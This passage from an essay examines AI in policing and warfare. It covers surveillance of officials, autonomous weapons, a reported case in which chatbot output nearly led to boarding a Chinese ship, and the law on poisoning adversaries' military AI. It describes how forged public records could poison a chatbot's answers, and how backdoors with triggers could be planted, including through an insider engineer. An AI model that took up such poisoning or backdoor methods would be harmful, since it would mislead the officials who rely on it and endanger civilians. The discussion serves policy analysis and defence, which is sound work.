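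AI may also make the remaining people easier to control. A second article in the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, which published Lian's, warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root out bureaucrats who slow-walk orders, leak or refuse to cooperate. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports that China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Soldiers might find it harder to get rid of such a system, but they or their sympathisers could try to deceive it. For example, a policeman who wants to let people through takes less of a risk if his body camera seems to show that he tried to stop them.

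Forecasts of full automation imply that there will be no soldiers left to win over. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. The systems it considers include robots that can fully replace soldiers. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, calls draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny "solved problems" once robots predominate. As an early sign, the essay describes a December 2024 assault near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi, in which armed ground vehicles and drones overran Russian positions with no Ukrainians on the battlefield.

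However, soldiers piloted those machines remotely and could have refused. Remote control still depends on a soldier, though it puts him out of earshot of anyone who might appeal to him. Severini also reports that both sides in Ukraine have used fully autonomous drones, which have killed people, but that most systems still need a continuous link. Police robots are less advanced. New York and about a dozen other American police departments have used a 400-pound cone-shaped robot, for which Lawfare lists only sensing equipment, such as cameras and microphones.

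*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that people have predicted autonomous weapons for more than 50 years, and jokes that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". Arendt's forecast of robot soldiers was one that failed. These failures are weak evidence about the next decade, though, because AI has improved so much since 2023. Lian's argument is more secure as a description of the present than as a prediction. Even if automation does come, armies will probably automate attacks on a trench before police automate the arrest of one person in a crowd, because the arrest requires a machine to restrain someone without hurting the people nearby.

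### Human, mixed and automated forces

The ruler of a fully human force can lose a few men at any time, but he seldom loses all of them unless refusals spread. In a mixed force, a lot depends on how he combines people and machines. Suppose the checkpoint camera has to recognise the organiser and the guard then has to stop her. If each fails independently with probability 0.2, she gets through whenever either fails, which happens with probability

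1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent.

If instead the camera closes a gate by itself, and a guard who knows her face can also stop her, she gets through only if both fail, which happens 4 percent of the time. Opponents therefore have an extra way through when a machine depends on people to act, and one fewer when people serve as its backup. Lian's autocrats are in the weaker position because their systems only detect people, and enforcement still depends on men.

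Deception may give opponents more leverage in countries that have few people to fall back on than in China. Carrozza and colleagues point out that China spent decades adding digital tools to an existing network of informants and officials, while other governments can now buy ready-made surveillance packages without such a network. If a package fails, those governments have less to put in its place, and an exploit that works in one country may work in others that bought the same product.

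A fully automated force leaves opponents no soldiers to appeal to, only a small technical staff. Severini thinks power will pass to the companies that make the machines, and some of those companies answer to foreign governments. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports that a US export-control order in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. This gave Washington, but not the citizens, leverage over any state that relied on the models.

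Deceiving machines cannot replace winning over soldiers in a fully automated state. It might stop the machines for an hour or a day, and opponents who were ready to seize the ruler or his control centre in that time could bring him down. But that would resemble a coup or a foreign raid, and whoever held the exploit could attempt it with or without public support. A popular movement has more to gain from deception while the security force still includes both humans and machines. Deception can keep organisers free long enough to win over the human guards, and the fear that every machine might fail at once gives the ruler a reason to keep employing them.

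## What are the dangers when an attack succeeds or is suspected?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, armed American personnel prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report said it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. Many outlets repeated the story without confirming it independently, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

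The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this conclusion in the standard report format, which apparently made it look like conventional analysis. The report circulated within the military, commanders planned an interception, and aircraft took off.

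Officials caught the error only shortly before the operation was due to begin, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. They looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the identification had come from a chatbot, and called off the operation. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on what checks, if any, the report had gone through before then.

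One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". But *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine account in Perfil, cautions that public evidence cannot show whether a boarding would have led to fighting. The ship's name, its real cargo and the chatbot's identity are also unknown.

Nobody has reported an attack. As far as is known, the chatbot simply made a mistake.

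### How a planted falsehood could take the same route

A third country that wanted the United States and China to clash could forge a cargo record for a Chinese ship and publish it on several shipping websites, without accessing a military computer. If an analyst asked about that ship, the chatbot might find the forgery and combine it with a genuine intercepted message. Events could then unfold as they did in the spring.

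The plan could easily fail, because classified sources might contradict the forgery and the attacker would have to guess which ship an analyst would ask about. But the attacker could forge records for hundreds of ships, and the audits of the Pravda network show that chatbots sometimes repeat planted material.

To tell the forgery from an ordinary mistake, investigators would first check the documents the chatbot had processed. If one contained the false claim, somebody might have planted it, or a shipping clerk might have made an honest error. If none did, the chatbot probably generated the claim itself, although poisoned training data could also be the cause. Investigators would need the exact version of the model and a record of the documents, and they would have to repeat the query many times because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

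Those records may not exist. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that US agencies use different tools under different safety standards and have no common standard for verifying their output.

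Even with good records, the conclusion depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 serious errors, and attackers caused ten of them. Investigators find the false claim in an outside document in 90 percent of the attacks and in 10 percent of the ordinary errors. That makes 9 attacks and 99 ordinary errors, so when they find such a document, the chance that they are looking at an attack is

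9 / (9 + 99), or about 8 percent.

If officials in the middle of a war instead assumed that half of all errors are attacks, the same document would make them 90 percent sure that this error was one. Hardly any public data exists to show which assumption is closer to the truth. Officials who overestimate how common attacks are may retaliate against a country that did nothing, while officials who underestimate it may leave the poisoned data in place.

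### Suspicion between states

Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) described a scenario in which commanders launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone has fed wrong information. It also reported on RAND workshops on AI and nuclear war. RAND wrote that many experts were concerned that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

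RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), produced for the British Foreign Office, analyses five scenarios to illustrate how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical national infrastructure could affect strategic stability. A companion RAND study, *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by using force. Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is.

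One finding is that AI systems that are vulnerable, or merely believed to be, undermine the credibility of British defence. An opponent who believes it can blind Britain's systems may take more risks, and an ally may doubt the warnings those systems produce. This can happen without an attack. A state could even gain something by falsely claiming to have poisoned a rival's models, since the rival would find it hard to prove that they were clean.

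Attribution is difficult because investigators first have to distinguish an attack from an ordinary malfunction and then find out who was responsible. RAND concludes that this ambiguity creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. It adds that the technology is becoming available to non-state actors, which lengthens the list of suspects. A criminal gang or a single activist could forge a cargo record, for instance. A government could also use such a group to hide its own involvement, or be blamed for something the group did without its knowledge.

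The most serious possible consequences involve nuclear weapons, because states may use the same satellites, communications and command posts for conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker who wanted only to hide some tanks might corrupt a system that also helps warn of nuclear missiles. The victim would see its warning system failing and might conclude that a nuclear first strike was coming. According to the companion study, armed forces also now depend on commercial cloud services, satellites and undersea cables that they don't control, so an attack on a company may disable military systems that the attacker did not know about.

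The study also finds that attacks on AI may tip the offence-defence balance towards offence. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In RAND's own drone tests, printed patches stopped working at the distances from which military aircraft watch vehicles. However, simple attacks on inputs often cost very little to try.

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Atlantic Council, March 2026) argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, and that humans are more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. It also argues that states will respond to physical damage and casualties whether or not AI was involved. Workshop participants ranked possible responses to an imagined attack in the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and rejected using a nuclear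 explosion to destroy electronics because it was politically unacceptable.

The ship incident partly supports this view. Beijing would have reacted to armed Americans on a Chinese ship, and would have cared much less which software had misread the manifest. Spies have also planted false cargo reports for centuries. But the Atlantic Council agrees with RAND that interference with AI can have serious consequences and is hard to distinguish from system failure. AI makes the problem worse because chatbots already produce plausible falsehoods, so a planted one attracts less attention. A chatbot's explanation of its own reasoning may also be wrong, whereas a human analyst can usually identify the document that misled him.

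The two organisations differ more on what governments should do. In the mildest of the Atlantic Council's future scenarios, armed forces manage the risks with disciplined computer security and reliable power supplies. RAND wants governments to treat attacks on AI as a danger to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. It recommends fallback systems, reviews after serious incidents, and channels through which rivals can talk before they misread each other. If the Americans had boarded the ship, Washington could have used those channels to try to persuade Beijing that a chatbot had caused the raid.

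### Harm to people outside the fight

An attacker who corrupts data often can't control who uses it. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White argues that poisoned data rarely stays in one military system, because civilian and military users share and reuse the same datasets. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* makes a similar point about systems that mix secret intelligence with commercial and public information. An attack meant only to fool a targeting system may cause economic losses, civilian harm or escalation.

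If a navy falsified public shipping records to hide its supply vessels, insurers would price voyages wrongly, ports would expect ships that never came, and a rescue service might search the wrong stretch of sea. A backdoor with a rare trigger would cause less widespread harm, but it could remain in every product built on the poisoned data, and White warns that such data may be impossible to remove completely.

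Deceiving a weapon can be even more dangerous to bystanders. False navigation signals may make an incoming drone miss a base, but the drone might then hit houses instead. Deception can also make a weapon's owner less careful. If an army tricks the recognition software in enemy drones into classifying its trucks as civilian, and the enemy finds out, the enemy can no longer rely on that classification and may start shooting at every truck on the road.

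FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two Democratic members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited an American strike on an Iranian elementary school as an example of AI misuse. The strike killed 123 children. Their letter says Americans have a right to know "if" faulty chatbot advice led to the deaths, which leaves open what part AI played.

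### What the law allows

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI. He relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad without acknowledging American involvement. Conti thinks poisoning fits this definition and could begin in peacetime. The president has to approve such an operation in a formal finding, and the government has to notify Congress. Conti considers using an engineer who secretly works for the attacker the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest.

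Conti recognises the danger to civilians and recommends poisoning only military systems, with triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also warns that an adversary may keep using a corrupted system and may blame the United States if the system kills civilians. But the danger to civilians is a serious weakness in his argument, because he counts an enemy's misfires and hesitation among the benefits of poisoning. A planner who wants misfires can't control where all of them will hit. Secrecy also makes it harder to calm a crisis, since a government that denies poisoning a system can't easily explain what it did.

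American authorisation doesn't make an operation lawful internationally. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether American sabotage of the data China needs to develop AI would be lawful. They think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, which the United Nations Charter generally prohibits. The rule against intervention is a more likely obstacle. It prohibits a state from coercing another in matters that the other, as a sovereign state, is free to decide.

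Corn and Jensen argue that whether an operation is coercive depends on the outcome the attacker intends. Corrupting data to dictate China's actions, or to deprive it of a protected prerogative, might be coercive, whereas a carefully limited operation to slow its research might not be. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, but say they aren't advocating sabotage. States have not settled the law. France holds that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even without coercion, while Britain denies that there is a separate rule on sovereignty.

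Stricter rules apply once an armed conflict begins. Distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precaution requires armed forces to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. White says these rules apply even when harm comes through code, and that a poisoning operation may count as an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage. A commander who has been deceived still has the duty of precaution. If he has reason to think his targeting system is corrupted, he should check its output another way or stop using it.

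The law is hard to apply because attackers usually poison data long before any fighting. White argues that the law of armed conflict does not cover the earlier act even if it causes harm in a later war, and that human rights law covers it only partly. He turns to the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people under humanitarian principles where treaties don't. On the orthodox view, this clause also applies only in armed conflict. White concedes that extending it to peacetime would not provide detailed rules or a way to identify the attacker.

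A citizen who interferes with police systems at home faces domestic law instead. Section 5201 of California's Vehicle Code, for example, forbids fitting a vehicle with a device that impairs an electronic police reader's ability to read its number plate. A cover that did this would therefore appear to be illegal even if an officer could still read the plate. Although drivers have to display a plate, pedestrians in many places have no general duty to keep their faces readable by a camera. Governments can impose one, as Hong Kong's did in October 2019 when it banned masks at demonstrations.
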